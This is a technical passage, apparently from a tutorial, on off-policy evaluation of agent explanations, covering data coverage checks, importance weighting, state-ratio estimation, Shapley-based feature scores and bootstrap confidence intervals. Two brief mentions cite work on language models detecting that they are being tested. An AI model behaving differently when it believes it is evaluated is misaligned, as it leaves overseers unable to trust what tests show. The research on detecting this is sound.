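This can go badly wrong at the junction. Suppose the analyst measures distance by sensor readings, every state in the right corridor is 0.3 from a logged state in the left one, and she sets $K$ to 1. Then $x$ must be at least 0.7, and the overall share must lie between 0.76 and 1.0. This range is much narrower than before, but it does not contain the true answer. The sensor governs every choice in the left corridor, so she could not have told from the log that the finding changes abruptly at the junction.

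Khan and colleagues suggest starting from the decision and working out how smooth the outcome would have to be to justify it, rather than settling on one value of $K$. In the Yahoo data, one policy was guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as $K$ was at most 0.5. Experts can then debate whether that limit on $K$ is plausible. Similarly, an analyst of the robot could report that the sensor governs most choices only if it governs at least 37.5% of those in the right corridor, and ask the engineers whether they believe it does.

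Some policies can be compared despite a gap in the data. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, studied agents that choose among eleven simulated business tools. When a new policy chooses a tool that the agent is permitted to use but the logging policy never tried, Li reports that policy's value as not identified and does not substitute a model's prediction. But if two policies choose the same untried tool in the same cases, the unknown results cancel when one value is subtracted from the other, so the difference between the policies is identifiable even though neither value is. For the same reason, a developer who changed only how the robot behaves in the left corridor could report how much the change affected the robot's overall reliance on the sensor without knowing what happens in the right corridor.

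### Finding the gaps in practice

The simplest check needs only the log and the deployed policy. The analyst runs the policy on each logged state and looks for actions that the log rarely or never contains there. At the junction, this would reveal the missing right turns. The check shows where the policy would take actions that the log barely covers, if at all, but not which states it would reach afterwards.

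Other checks require a sample of the situations the agent faces in deployment, perhaps from a simulator or a short supervised trial. For language models, developers can often run the new model on a set of tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can tell that they are being tested, uses new test runs from each model so that the transcripts reflect that model's own behaviour.

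**Nearest neighbours.** For each deployed situation, the analyst can measure the average distance to the most similar logged ones. A large distance suggests a gap. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a few lines of code that do this for actions, but warns that real systems need a version that takes the state into account. For example, braking is common in any driving log, but braking on ice may not be. Varied data still needs this check, because it can have few records near the relevant decisions. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) used the distance to the ten nearest records to compare datasets for learning to schedule factory jobs. The dataset with the most records close to a good policy's decisions had only about half as many distinct state-action pairs as one made from random decisions.

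Distances also depend on which features the analyst includes and how she scales them. With hundreds of features, two situations can be close on nearly all of them but differ on the one that matters, such as which corridor the robot is in.

**Density models.** A density model estimates how common each kind of situation is in the log, so a situation met in deployment may be outside the log if its estimate is low. These estimates can be unreliable. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) fitted five kinds of density model to the same medical dataset and scored how well each predicted held-out records (lower is better). The best scored 4.3, three scored between 61 and 81, and the worst scored over 30,000. The choice of model could therefore greatly change which situations an analyst thinks the log covers.

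**Classifiers.** The analyst can train a classifier to tell logged situations from deployed ones and test it on examples it has not seen. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference. At the junction, the best rule is to guess "log" for every left turn and "deployment" for every right turn, which is correct 85% of the time. In general, the best achievable accuracy is $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$, so an accuracy of 85% implies a TV distance of at least 0.7, apart from sampling error.

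Low accuracy is much weaker evidence, because a better classifier might have found a difference. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a trade-off in which simple classifiers miss complicated patterns, while flexible ones need more training data, which leaves less for the test. *Failing Loudly* (2018) notes that a popular alternative, a family of statistical tests based on similarity scores, loses much of its power when there are many variables.

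High classifier accuracy can also mislead, because the difference the classifier picks up may have nothing to do with the explanation. For example, a classifier could separate two logs perfectly by their dates. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear classifier can separate test prompts from real users' prompts using a model's internal activations. This is good evidence that the two sets differ, but not that the model behaves differently on them. To check that, the analyst has to compare how well the finding holds on prompts that the classifier scores as typical of each set.

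**Readable rules.** The scores from the checks above do not show where an explanation applies. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) introduced OverRule, a method that describes the covered region with readable rules such as "under 30 and female, or married". It first finds a compact rule that includes nearly all the records. Within that region, it looks for a second rule describing where every action the new policy might take had at least a minimum probability in the log.

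The researchers applied OverRule to insurance records of patients who received opioids after surgery, to find the kinds of patient who sometimes received high doses and sometimes low ones. The rules covered 27% of patients. Two surgeons and a medical student found them easy to interpret, and one surgeon confirmed that a type of surgery the rules excluded is rarely followed by an opioid prescription. The researchers also applied OverRule to guidelines for treating urinary infections, and an infectious disease specialist agreed that the rules identified the cases where doctors use the guidelines. These assessments are encouraging, but they are the opinions of only four people. The rules mostly excluded features that were rare on their own and tended to miss combinations, such as two common kinds of surgery that never occur together. The researchers left open how well the method works with many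 variables.

Missing combinations are the main reason coverage is hard to check in high dimensions. With two or three variables, an analyst can plot the logged and deployed situations and compare them. But twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations and thirty have about a billion, so even a very large log will lack most of them. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) notes that good overlap is hard to achieve with even a moderate number of variables, and that a weaker condition, which requires every new situation to lie between recorded ones, also soon becomes hard to meet.

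This conflicts with the usual advice on confounding, which is to keep every variable that influenced the logged actions. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that the assumption of coverage becomes stronger as more variables are kept. If every patient has at least some fixed chance of receiving each treatment, there is a limit to how much the treated and untreated groups can differ on average across the recorded variables, and that limit tightens as the number of variables grows. Real groups often differ by more. An analyst should therefore keep the variables that affect both actions and results, but has good reason to drop those that affect neither.

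### Taking the agent to new situations

An analyst who can run the agent in a simulator can fill a gap with new data. In an early example, Frost and colleagues made clips of an agent moving through a grid of rooms. An exploratory policy took over at a random point in an ordinary run and returned control to the agent after a fixed number of steps. The researchers called the results *counterfactual trajectories* because they show what the agent would do if it found itself in the new place.

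Walking the agent to each state guarantees that the state is reachable, at least in the training environment. Placing the agent directly into random states would be easier, but many of those might be impossible to reach. The method does not help if the real environment contains states that the training environment lacks, or if actions generally have different effects there. It also assumes that the agent's choices depend only on its current state. An agent with a memory might behave differently after being steered to a state than after reaching it on its own.

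In one task of the user study, people had to pick the agent's real continuation from three videos, in a room where it usually failed. Those who had seen the counterfactual trajectories were right 36.4% of the time, compared with 14.6% for people who had seen the moments when the agent was most decided, and 4% for people who had seen random clips. The difference was statistically significant, with ten people in each group. Guessing would have scored 33.3%, so the counterfactual clips mainly prevented people from being misled. The other two groups' clips all began in a room where the agent usually succeeded, and one of the wrong answers showed a success, which probably explains their very low scores. In the other task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, the three groups scored 69%, 64% and 63%, and the differences were not significant.

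Frost and colleagues aimed for an even spread over all reachable states because they did not know where the agent would start once deployed. This is reasonable for finding surprises, but it gives equal weight to reachable states that the deployed policy may never enter. The researchers suggest steering towards likelier states if the user knows which those are.

At the junction, an exploratory policy could take the robot into the right corridor for half of its passages. The analyst would find that the battery governs every choice there, so $x$ is 0 and the range from 0.2 to 1.0 shrinks to 0.2. But if she weighted the passages equally, she would report that the sensor governs 50% of choices. To get the correct 20%, she has to weight her result for each corridor by how often the deployed policy goes there on its own.

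## Reweighting the log to match the deployed policy

If a log contains every situation that matters but in the wrong proportions, an analyst can use *importance weighting*, which gives each record more or less weight so that the proportions match those in deployment.

### Turning one average into another

Let $g(s)$ be any finding about the deployed policy in situation $s$, such as whether the obstacle sensor governs its choice. The analyst wants the average of $g$ in deployment but has only records from the log. Multiplying and dividing by the log's frequencies changes nothing:

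$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,g(s) = \sum_s d_{\log}(s)\,\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\log}(s)}\,g(s)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the log in which each record counts $w(s) = d_\pi(s)/d_{\log}(s)$ times.

At the robot's junction, 900 of the 1,000 logged runs turn left, but only 20% of runs do in deployment. Each left turn gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222, and each right turn a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8. The 900 left turns now count as 200 and the 100 right turns as 800. The sensor governs the choice only in the left corridor, so the corrected share of runs in which it does so is 200 out of 1,000, or 0.2, which is the true figure.

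The analyst doesn't need to know either state distribution to compute these weights. If both policies start in the same way and act in the same environment, everything except the actions cancels when she divides the probability of a run under one policy by its probability under the other:

$$\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\log}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\log}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Which of these ratios she should use depends on her claim. For a claim about the state at step $t$, she needs the ratios for the actions before $t$, because those actions brought the agent there. For example, the turn at the junction determines which corridor the robot enters, so she should weight anything she finds in the corridor by the ratio for that turn. She doesn't need the ratios for the robot's later actions in the corridor, because those actions don't affect how it got there. For a claim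 about the result of the action at step $t$, she also needs the ratio for that action.

### How much a weighted log is worth

The corrected share depends mostly on 100 right turns, each counted eight times, so it is less reliable than an average over 1,000 runs of the deployed robot. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

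If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of records. At the junction, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 6,444, so the effective sample size is $1{,}000^2 / 6{,}444$, or about 155. Weighting has removed the error in the average but reduced the effective sample size by about 85%.

The formula uses only the weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) points out that it therefore ignores which quantity the analyst is averaging, and that this can introduce a substantial error. Suppose someone collected many logs of 1,000 runs and weighted each one. The effective sample size would be the same for the battery's share and the sensor's, but the number of right and left turns would vary by chance, and this would affect the two estimates very differently. The battery's share would vary as much as if it came from only 28 runs of the deployed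 robot, because every extra right turn adds 8 to its total. The sensor's share would vary as little as if it came from 36,000 runs, because an extra left turn adds only 0.222.

Self-normalising, which means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000, makes the two shares add up to one. The effective sample size for both is then about 560 runs. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace the approximations behind the formula for this number and conclude that it is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation. A very low value is still a useful warning, because it nearly always means that a handful of records determine the answer.

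Medical logs can produce very low effective sample sizes. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used registry data to evaluate a learned policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke. The weighted records of 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of the total, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was about $10^{15}$. Capping the weights at 10 and combining them with a predictive model made the estimate more stable, but it still differed from a purely model-based estimate by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02.

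If the deployed policy always chooses the same action in a given state, the weights can be zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes weighting in this case as picking out the patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends. Unless the policy closely resembles the doctors' practice, only a tiny fraction of the histories have a nonzero weight.

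### Weights over many steps

The registry's weight can be so large because the ratios multiply. Suppose each run passes five junctions like the first, and the turn at each one does not depend on earlier turns. At one junction, the squared weight averages 6.444, so 1,000 logged runs are worth 155 runs of the deployed robot. Over five junctions, it averages $6.444^5$, or about 11,000, so about 11,000 logged runs are worth one run of the deployed robot.

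By the calculation above, the log is worth less than a tenth of a run, but an analyst who computed the effective sample size from her own log might not notice. Most logs of 1,000 such runs would contain about eight runs with three right turns and none with four or five, and the formula would give about 13. It cannot account for the missing runs with four or five right turns, which make up 74% of the deployed robot's runs. The average weight is a better warning. It should be close to 1 in a large enough log, but here it would be about 0.26.

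The analyst can reduce the problem by leaving out ratios she doesn't need. For the corridor after the second junction, only the first two turns matter. Averaged over the logging policy's choices, each later ratio equals one, so omitting it causes no bias. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, prove that the shorter product varies less than the full one whenever the policies differ later in the run. If the ratios at different steps are independent, its variance is

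$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}(1+\chi_k^2) - 1$$

where $\chi_k^2$ is the variance of the ratio at step $k$. At the junction this is 5.444, which gives the same growth as before: about 41 after two turns and 11,000 after five.

The weights for late steps are therefore still just as unstable. Analysts can instead weight each step by the ratio of the two state distributions at that step. The table compares the three kinds of weight for the corridor finding, assuming the analyst knows the state ratio exactly.

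| Weight | What the analyst needs | What 1,000 runs are worth after junctions 1, 3 and 5 | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product over the whole run | Both policies' probabilities for every logged action | 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09 | A few runs dominate every estimate |
| Product up to the step in question | The same probabilities, up to that step | 155, 3.7 and 0.09 | A few runs dominate estimates for late steps |
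| Ratio of state distributions | An estimate of the ratio, and a complete description of the state | 155, 155 and 155 | A poor estimate of the ratio biases the result, perhaps without any extreme weights to give warning |

The ranking in the table does not hold for every estimate. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step problem in which the estimated total reward had a variance of 0.23 with whole-run weights, 0.27 with products up to each step, and 0.32 with exact state ratios. The total adds weighted rewards from several steps, so errors at different steps can partly cancel, and changing the weights can reduce this cancellation. State ratios usually work better in long runs. Under mild assumptions, the variance with whole-run weights grows exponentially with the length of the run,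 while with the other two it can sometimes grow only as the square of the length.

Multiplying the ratios also magnifies errors in the probabilities. If an analyst has to estimate the probability of each action the doctors took, her estimates might be 10% too low at every step. Those probabilities are in the denominator, so after 20 steps her weight would be about 8.2 times too large.

Language models are an extreme case because each *token*, a word or part of a word, is a separate action. Suppose two versions of a model are so similar that the ratio for each token has a variance of only 0.001. Over 10,000 independent tokens, the formula gives a variance of about 22,000, so an analyst would need about 22,000 old responses to match one new response. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) note in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* that responses often exceed 10,000 tokens.

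Developers routinely face this problem when they train a new version of a model on an older version's responses. Many training methods weight each token only by its own ratio, ignoring whether the new version would have written the text before it. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) shows that a token can have an ordinary ratio even when it follows text that the new version would almost never produce. When Lei and colleagues delayed the use of responses by two training steps, methods that ignored the earlier text became unstable and earned much lower rewards.

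Both teams alter the exact product. Lei and colleagues replace the ratios for the earlier text with the smallest of them, and Zhang and colleagues clip the product to limits that widen over the course of the response. Both report better training results. A biased weight can be good enough for training because developers can check the trained model on new tasks. An analyst who uses such a weight to estimate how often a model does something can't check the estimate in a comparable way unless she also collects new responses.

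### Estimating a state ratio

The state ratio avoids the long products by averaging over them. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon* proves that this ratio equals the average product weight among all logged runs that reach the same state and action at the same step. In the five-junction example, some robots reach the fifth right-hand corridor after four left turns and others after four right turns. Their product weights differ enormously but average 8, the same as at a single junction.

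*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the products are unnecessary. An agent moves around a ring of states. The logging policy usually moves clockwise, and the deployed policy moves anticlockwise with the same probability. By symmetry, each policy spends equal time in every state in the long run, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere and findings about the states need no correction. But if each policy moves in its preferred direction 90% of the time, an analyst using the product weights after ten steps would need over a billion logged runs to match one new run.

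In most problems, the analyst has to estimate the ratio. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* does this by balancing arrivals. In the long run, how often the deployed policy is in a state must equal how often it arrives there from other states. Suppose each logged arrival at state $s'$ came from a state $s$ by an action $a$. The correct weights then satisfy

$$w(s') = \mathbb{E}\left[w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\log}(a \mid s)} \;\middle|\; s'\right]$$

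for every $s'$. In words, a state's weight is the average, over logged arrivals, of the previous state's weight times the ratio for the action that led from one to the other. Most states in a large problem have too few arrivals to check this one by one. The method therefore trains a second function to find the combination of states in which the equation fails worst, and adjusts the weights until even that failure is small.

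This solves the variance problem but requires more assumptions. The log must cover every relevant state, and the recorded state must include everything that affects what happens next. If the robot remembers its previous turn but the log does not record it, two different situations will get the same weight. The function used to detect failures must also be flexible enough to find them.

For a language model, using the state ratio doesn't help. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it. With no other histories to average over, the state ratio equals the product of the token ratios for that text. An analyst could group texts into broader categories, such as refusals and answers, but she would then have to assume that the model behaves alike on every text in a category, and it is often simpler to run the new model.

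### Where the state distribution enters a feature score

For a rate, the weights apply to a finding that the analyst has already made in each state. For some feature attributions, they change the finding itself. Shapley values divide credit for an action among $n$ inputs. If $v(C)$ is the probability of the action when the agent can see only the inputs in set $C$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

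where $F$ is the set of all inputs. The bracket is how much the probability changes when the agent gains input $i$. The fraction weights these changes so that every order of revealing the inputs counts equally.

A policy says what to do when the agent sees everything, so someone has to define $v(C)$ for the other cases. SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning, is the method of Beechey and colleagues from the road-sign example. Its *behaviour characteristic function* is

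$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

Here $s_C$ stands for the visible inputs, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the policy is in state $s'$ when those inputs have their current values. When no input is visible, the conditional distribution is the policy's whole state distribution.

Beechey and colleagues chose the average because, of all the policies that use only the inputs in $C$, its action probabilities are closest to the original policy's in squared error. They also considered retraining the agent without the hidden inputs, but that would explain a different agent. Another option was to replace the hidden inputs with a special value meaning "unknown", but an agent that had never encountered this value would not necessarily treat it that way.

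To see how much the log matters, suppose the robot slows down in the left corridor if its sensor detects an obstacle, and in the right corridor if its battery is low. Obstacles and low batteries each occur half the time, independently of each other and of the corridor. The analyst wants to explain why the robot slows down in the left corridor when it detects an obstacle and has a full battery. The table gives $v(C)$ under the log's state distribution and under the deployment state distribution.

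| Visible inputs | Log (90% left) | Deployment (20% left) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corridor | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensor | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Battery | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Corridor and sensor | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corridor and battery | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensor and battery | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For example, if only the sensor is visible, the robot is certain to slow down in the left corridor and has a 50% chance of doing so in the right one. The log gives $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, and deployment gives $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Putting each column into the Shapley formula gives these scores:

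| Input | Score from the log | Score in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Sensor | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| Battery | −0.025 | −0.20 |

When the scores are computed from the log, the sensor accounts for nearly all of the decision. In deployment the corridor matters more, because the robot is usually in the right-hand one, so knowing that it is in the left one this time is informative. The full battery counts against slowing down because it would have kept the robot from slowing down in the right corridor. Both columns use the same policy and state. Weighting the log's records by 0.222 and 8 before averaging gives the deployment scores.

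Another version of the method fills in hidden inputs with values from the overall state distribution, whatever the visible inputs are. This gives a score of zero to any input the policy never uses. Beechey and colleagues prefer their own version because mixing inputs from different states can create states that cannot exist. Here the three inputs are independent, so both versions give the same scores, which depend on how often the robot goes left.

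If the analyst only wants to know which input would change the robot's choice, she can vary each one separately. In this state, changing the sensor or the corridor would change the choice, whichever log she uses. The Shapley scores also measure how informative each input is, given where the robot usually goes. She should state which of these her explanation reports.

### Learning feature scores from old data

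Exact scores take too long to compute when there are many inputs, because each additional input doubles the number of sets $C$. FastSVERL, the method in Beechey and Şimşek, trains two neural networks instead. One receives a state with some inputs masked and predicts the probability of an action. Masking makes states that differ only in the masked inputs identical, so its most accurate prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is $v(C)$. The other network learns to turn these averages into scores.

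The average that the network learns is over the states in its training data. If those states come from the agent's *replay buffer*, a store of its experience during training, many of them reflect policies that the agent has since abandoned. The correct weight would be $p^\pi(s)/p^{\mathcal{B}}(s)$, the ratio of the final policy's state distribution to the buffer's. Beechey and Şimşek note that neither distribution is available and use a ratio of action probabilities in its place:

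$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\ell(s_t;\beta)\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the version of the agent that took action $a_t$, and $\ell(s_t;\beta)$ is the network's prediction error in state $s_t$.

In Mastermind-222, the 53-state version of Mastermind, this weight reduced the error from old data, but the final policy's own data still gave the best results. The same was true of a network that explained the agent's predictions of its future reward.

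They also tried two ways of controlling extreme weights in a grid with seven states:

- **Normalising** meant dividing the weights in each training batch by their sum. Without it, weighting was less accurate than using no weights at all. With it, weighting gave the best results from old data, so they normalised the weights in all their experiments with such data.
- **Clipping** meant forcing every weight into a range around 1. It made the results worse, and tighter limits made them worse still. The three ranges they tried had almost the same upper limit, between 1.990 and 1.998, but lower limits of 0.010, 0.005 and 0.002. The differences between them therefore probably come from how nearly each range allowed the network to ignore some records.

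In larger games, researchers can't measure accuracy because they can't compute the exact scores. Beechey and Şimşek trained their networks on versions of Mastermind with up to 280 billion states and found that the training error stabilised. They caution that this does not measure accuracy. The error would also stabilise for a network that learned perfectly from the wrong mixture of states.

### What the same-step weight corrects

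The weight in FastSVERL is the ratio for the action taken in state $s_t$. But a finding about a state requires the ratios for the actions that led there, as the junction example shows. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests that the weight does not correct the state distribution.

Consider all the times an earlier policy $\pi_t$ was in some state $s$, and suppose it had at least some chance of taking every action that the final policy might take there. The prediction error $\ell(s;\beta)$ depends on the state but not on the logged action, since the method averages it over actions drawn at random. The average weighted error in that state is then

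$$\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)}\,\ell(s;\beta) = \ell(s;\beta)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \ell(s;\beta)$$

The earlier policy's probabilities cancel and the final policy's add up to one, so the average weight in every state is 1, however much the two policies differ. This holds for every earlier version in the buffer, so weighting doesn't change the expected value of the whole loss. A state that is nine times too common in the buffer is still nine times too common after weighting.

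Suppose the old robot slowed down at random in half of its passages through each corridor. The corridor, sensor and battery fully determine the deployed robot's choice, so the same-step weight is 2 if the old robot made the same choice and 0 if it didn't. Of the 900 passages through the left corridor, about 450 get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0, so they still count as 900. The 100 on the right still count as 100, and the sensor's share remains 0.9. The weight for the turn at the junction gives the correct share of 0.2. That weight is in the data, but FastSVERL would apply it to the junction itself, one step before the corridor that needs correcting.

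Some reinforcement learning methods take a similar shortcut, weighting by the current action's ratio and ignoring the difference in states. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) criticise this in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*. The exact correction multiplies the state ratio by the action ratio, and their estimate of it led to better policies in two simulations. These methods still need the action ratio because the quantity they average depends on the logged action. FastSVERL averages an error that does not depend on that action, so the action ratio adds only noise to the estimate of its expected value.

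Weighting may have helped in the experiments because they used finite data and normalised weights, whereas the calculation concerns averages over unlimited data with unnormalised weights. The explanation that follows is conjecture.

Normalising the weights may favour recent data. For example, a batch might contain two records, one from a version identical to the final policy and one from an early version. The recent record's weight is always 1, and the early record's weight is 2 or 0 with equal probability. Before normalising, both weights average 1. After normalising, the early record's share of the batch is either two thirds or zero, which averages one third, and the recent record's share averages two thirds. If recent versions visit much the same states as the final policy, this shift brings the reweighted data closer to what the final policy would generate. The effect would be small in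 a large batch unless some weights were extreme.

A finite buffer may have a similar effect. If an early version of the policy took the final policy's preferred action only 1% of the time in some state, that action gets a weight of about 100 and the others get almost nothing. With ten records of the state, there is a 90% chance that none shows the preferred action. The state then almost disappears from the training data, which helps if the final policy rarely visits such states. When the preferred action does appear, the state counts about ten times too much.

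The grid results fit this account but do not prove it. Weights that add noise without correcting anything should do harm, and the unnormalised weights did. A direct test would be to compute the true state ratios, which is feasible with 7 or 53 states, and train the network with them. It would also help to check whether the normalised weights bring the buffer's state frequencies closer to the final policy's. Until someone runs these checks, an analyst cannot safely assume that same-step weights have corrected a log's mix of situations.

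### When the agent changes faster than its explanation

Developers may also want to explain an agent while it is still learning. Retraining the explanation after every change would be slow, so Beechey and Şimşek updated the explanation networks alongside the agent, using the same data. They compared 1, 2, 10 and 50 explanation updates per agent update.

In Mastermind-222, with one or two updates, the error in the scores rose sharply partway through training, as the agent's play rapidly improved. The networks still matched its previous behaviour, so the explanation was least accurate when the agent was changing most. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low throughout. The extra updates made little difference for explanations of action choices in the seven-state grid, where the error was already small.

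The error was also low at the very start, but only because neither the agent nor the explanation network had been trained. An untrained agent's choices hardly depend on its inputs, so the correct scores are near zero, and so are the outputs of an untrained explanation network. Measuring accuracy only at the start would have made even the slowest update rate look adequate.

A company that updates a deployed agent every few weeks can run into the same delay. To check whether the old feature scores still apply, its engineers could compare the old and new versions' choices in a set of recorded states. A large difference would be a good reason to retrain the explanation, but the scores may no longer apply even if the difference is small. A few changed choices early in a run can send the agent to different states, and the scores for a decision depend on those states even if the decision itself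 is the same.

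## Putting a confidence bound on the explanation

After reweighting her log, the analyst at the junction reports that the obstacle sensor governs 20% of the deployed robot's choices. Another 1,000 runs by the old robot would have given her a slightly different figure. She can express this uncertainty with a *confidence interval*, a range calculated from the log. If she applied the same method to many such logs, a stated share of the ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. Statisticians call this share the interval's coverage, which is unrelated to the situations a log covers.

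Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates one policy's results from another policy's data. Researchers developed its confidence intervals for a policy's average *return*, the total reward in a run, but an analyst can usually replace the return with another number computed from the run, such as 1 if the sensor governed the choice and 0 if it didn't. Shapley scores are harder to bound because they use averages over the states that match the visible inputs. Each of these is one weighted average divided by another, so the interval has to allow for errors in both.

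### Why one log gives a tight bound and a loose one

In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published a method called *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*. As Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, describe it, the method applies a *concentration inequality* to weighted returns. Such an inequality limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average, whatever the sample size. The 2015 version suits the very uneven values that weighting produces. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler. If $n$ independent values all lie within a range of width $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

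$$\left|\bar{X} - \mathbb{E}[X]\right| \le R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.043, so the interval extends 0.043 times $R$ on either side of the estimate.

The values here are the weighted findings. For the sensor's share they are 0.222 or 0, so $R$ is 0.222 and the interval is 0.2 plus or minus 0.01. For the battery's share they are 8 or 0, so $R$ is 8 and the interval is 0.8 plus or minus 0.34. The upper end of that interval, 1.14, is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1.

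But the battery determines every choice that the sensor doesn't, so the two shares add up to 1. The analyst can subtract the sensor's interval from 1 and report that the battery's share is between 0.79 and 0.81. The wide interval came from what she chose to average, since the log contains enough information for the narrow one.

The same trick works more generally. The weights average 1, so for any constant $c$ the estimate

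$$c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(g_i - c)$$

has the same expected value as the ordinary weighted average of the finding $g$. If $c$ is 1 for the battery's share, every right turn contributes exactly 1 and every left turn contributes $1 - 0.222$, so $R$ is again 0.222. The large weights now multiply zeros. A *doubly robust* estimate replaces the constant with a model's prediction for each situation. It is accurate if either the weights or the predictions are right, and it is most precise when the predictions are good in the situations that have large weights.

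The analyst should choose her estimate before seeing the intervals, or choose it using a separate set of runs. If she computes two 95% intervals and reports whichever is narrower, the reported interval could miss the true value up to 10% of the time.

Even a good inequality can't give a useful bound from a log of realistic size when many ratios multiply. With five junctions in a row, the largest weight is $8^5$, or 32,768. Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 200 billion logged runs to estimate the share of runs that turn right at all five junctions to within 0.1.

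### Intervals that need less data

The *bootstrap* replaces the inequality with repeated sampling. The analyst draws 1,000 runs at random from her 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputes the estimate. She does this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the plain estimate of the battery's share, this range would be about 0.65 to 0.95, less than half as wide as Hoeffding's. According to Hanna and colleagues, earlier work had found that bootstrapping weighted returns could require about a tenth as much data as concentration inequalities. They call bootstrap intervals "semi-safe" because, with a finite log, the intervals can miss the true value more often than intended.

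Bootstrap intervals can also miss the true value completely. If all 1,000 logged turns went left, every resample would look exactly like the original. With self-normalised weights, the interval for the sensor's share would run from 1.0 to 1.0, although the true share is 0.2.

*Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) proves that bootstrap intervals approach their intended accuracy as the log grows, for estimates that rely on a fitted model of the environment or of future reward. The proof assumes that every state and action the deployed policy produces appears in the log with at least some minimum frequency. This almost never holds with infinitely many states, and a finite concentrability coefficient is not enough for the proof.

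In a small grid game called Frozen Lake, they drew 200 random logs of each size and counted how often the interval contained the true value. The rate was near the target for large logs but far too low for logs of fewer than 50 episodes. They could largely correct this by adding copies of the data with every reward raised or lowered by a quarter of the standard deviation, which typically made the intervals slightly too wide. They chose that amount because it worked in their test environments. Where the logs covered some situations poorly, they pulled the fitted model towards default values. The bootstrap then works even if situations are missing, but its interval is for the distorted estimate, and some of their intervals for a simulated running robot missed the true value.

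Hanna and colleagues tested two bootstrap methods that use a model of the environment. The *model-based bootstrap* fits a model to each resample and runs the deployed policy inside it. The *weighted doubly robust bootstrap* uses a model only to reduce the noise in a weighted estimate, so a bad model cannot bias the result when the log is large. On two simulated tasks, the 95% lower bounds were too high in about 5% of repetitions or fewer, except with extremely small logs. When they used a kind of model that could not represent one of the environments, the model-based bound settled at a value that was too low, and more data didn't help. They warn that a wrong model can also make the bound too high, which is more dangerous.

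They recommend the doubly robust version when nobody knows how good the model is. The model-based version may be the only option when the logging policy's probabilities are unknown, as when doctors made the logged decisions. In a small log, the doubly robust estimate is biased towards the logging policy's results, so an explanation based on it will make a new agent look more like the old one than it is.

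*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) does not need the logged action probabilities. It estimates the ratio of the two policies' state distributions by requiring arrivals and departures to balance. To get an interval, it slightly reweights the logged steps, first to raise the estimate as much as possible and then to lower it as much as possible. Over 200 repetitions, the intervals contained the true value at close to the intended rate in a two-choice problem and two small games, but less often than intended on a simulated robot arm. The "true value" for the arm was the median estimate of many networks trained on logged data, so that test could detect noise but not an error that all the networks shared.

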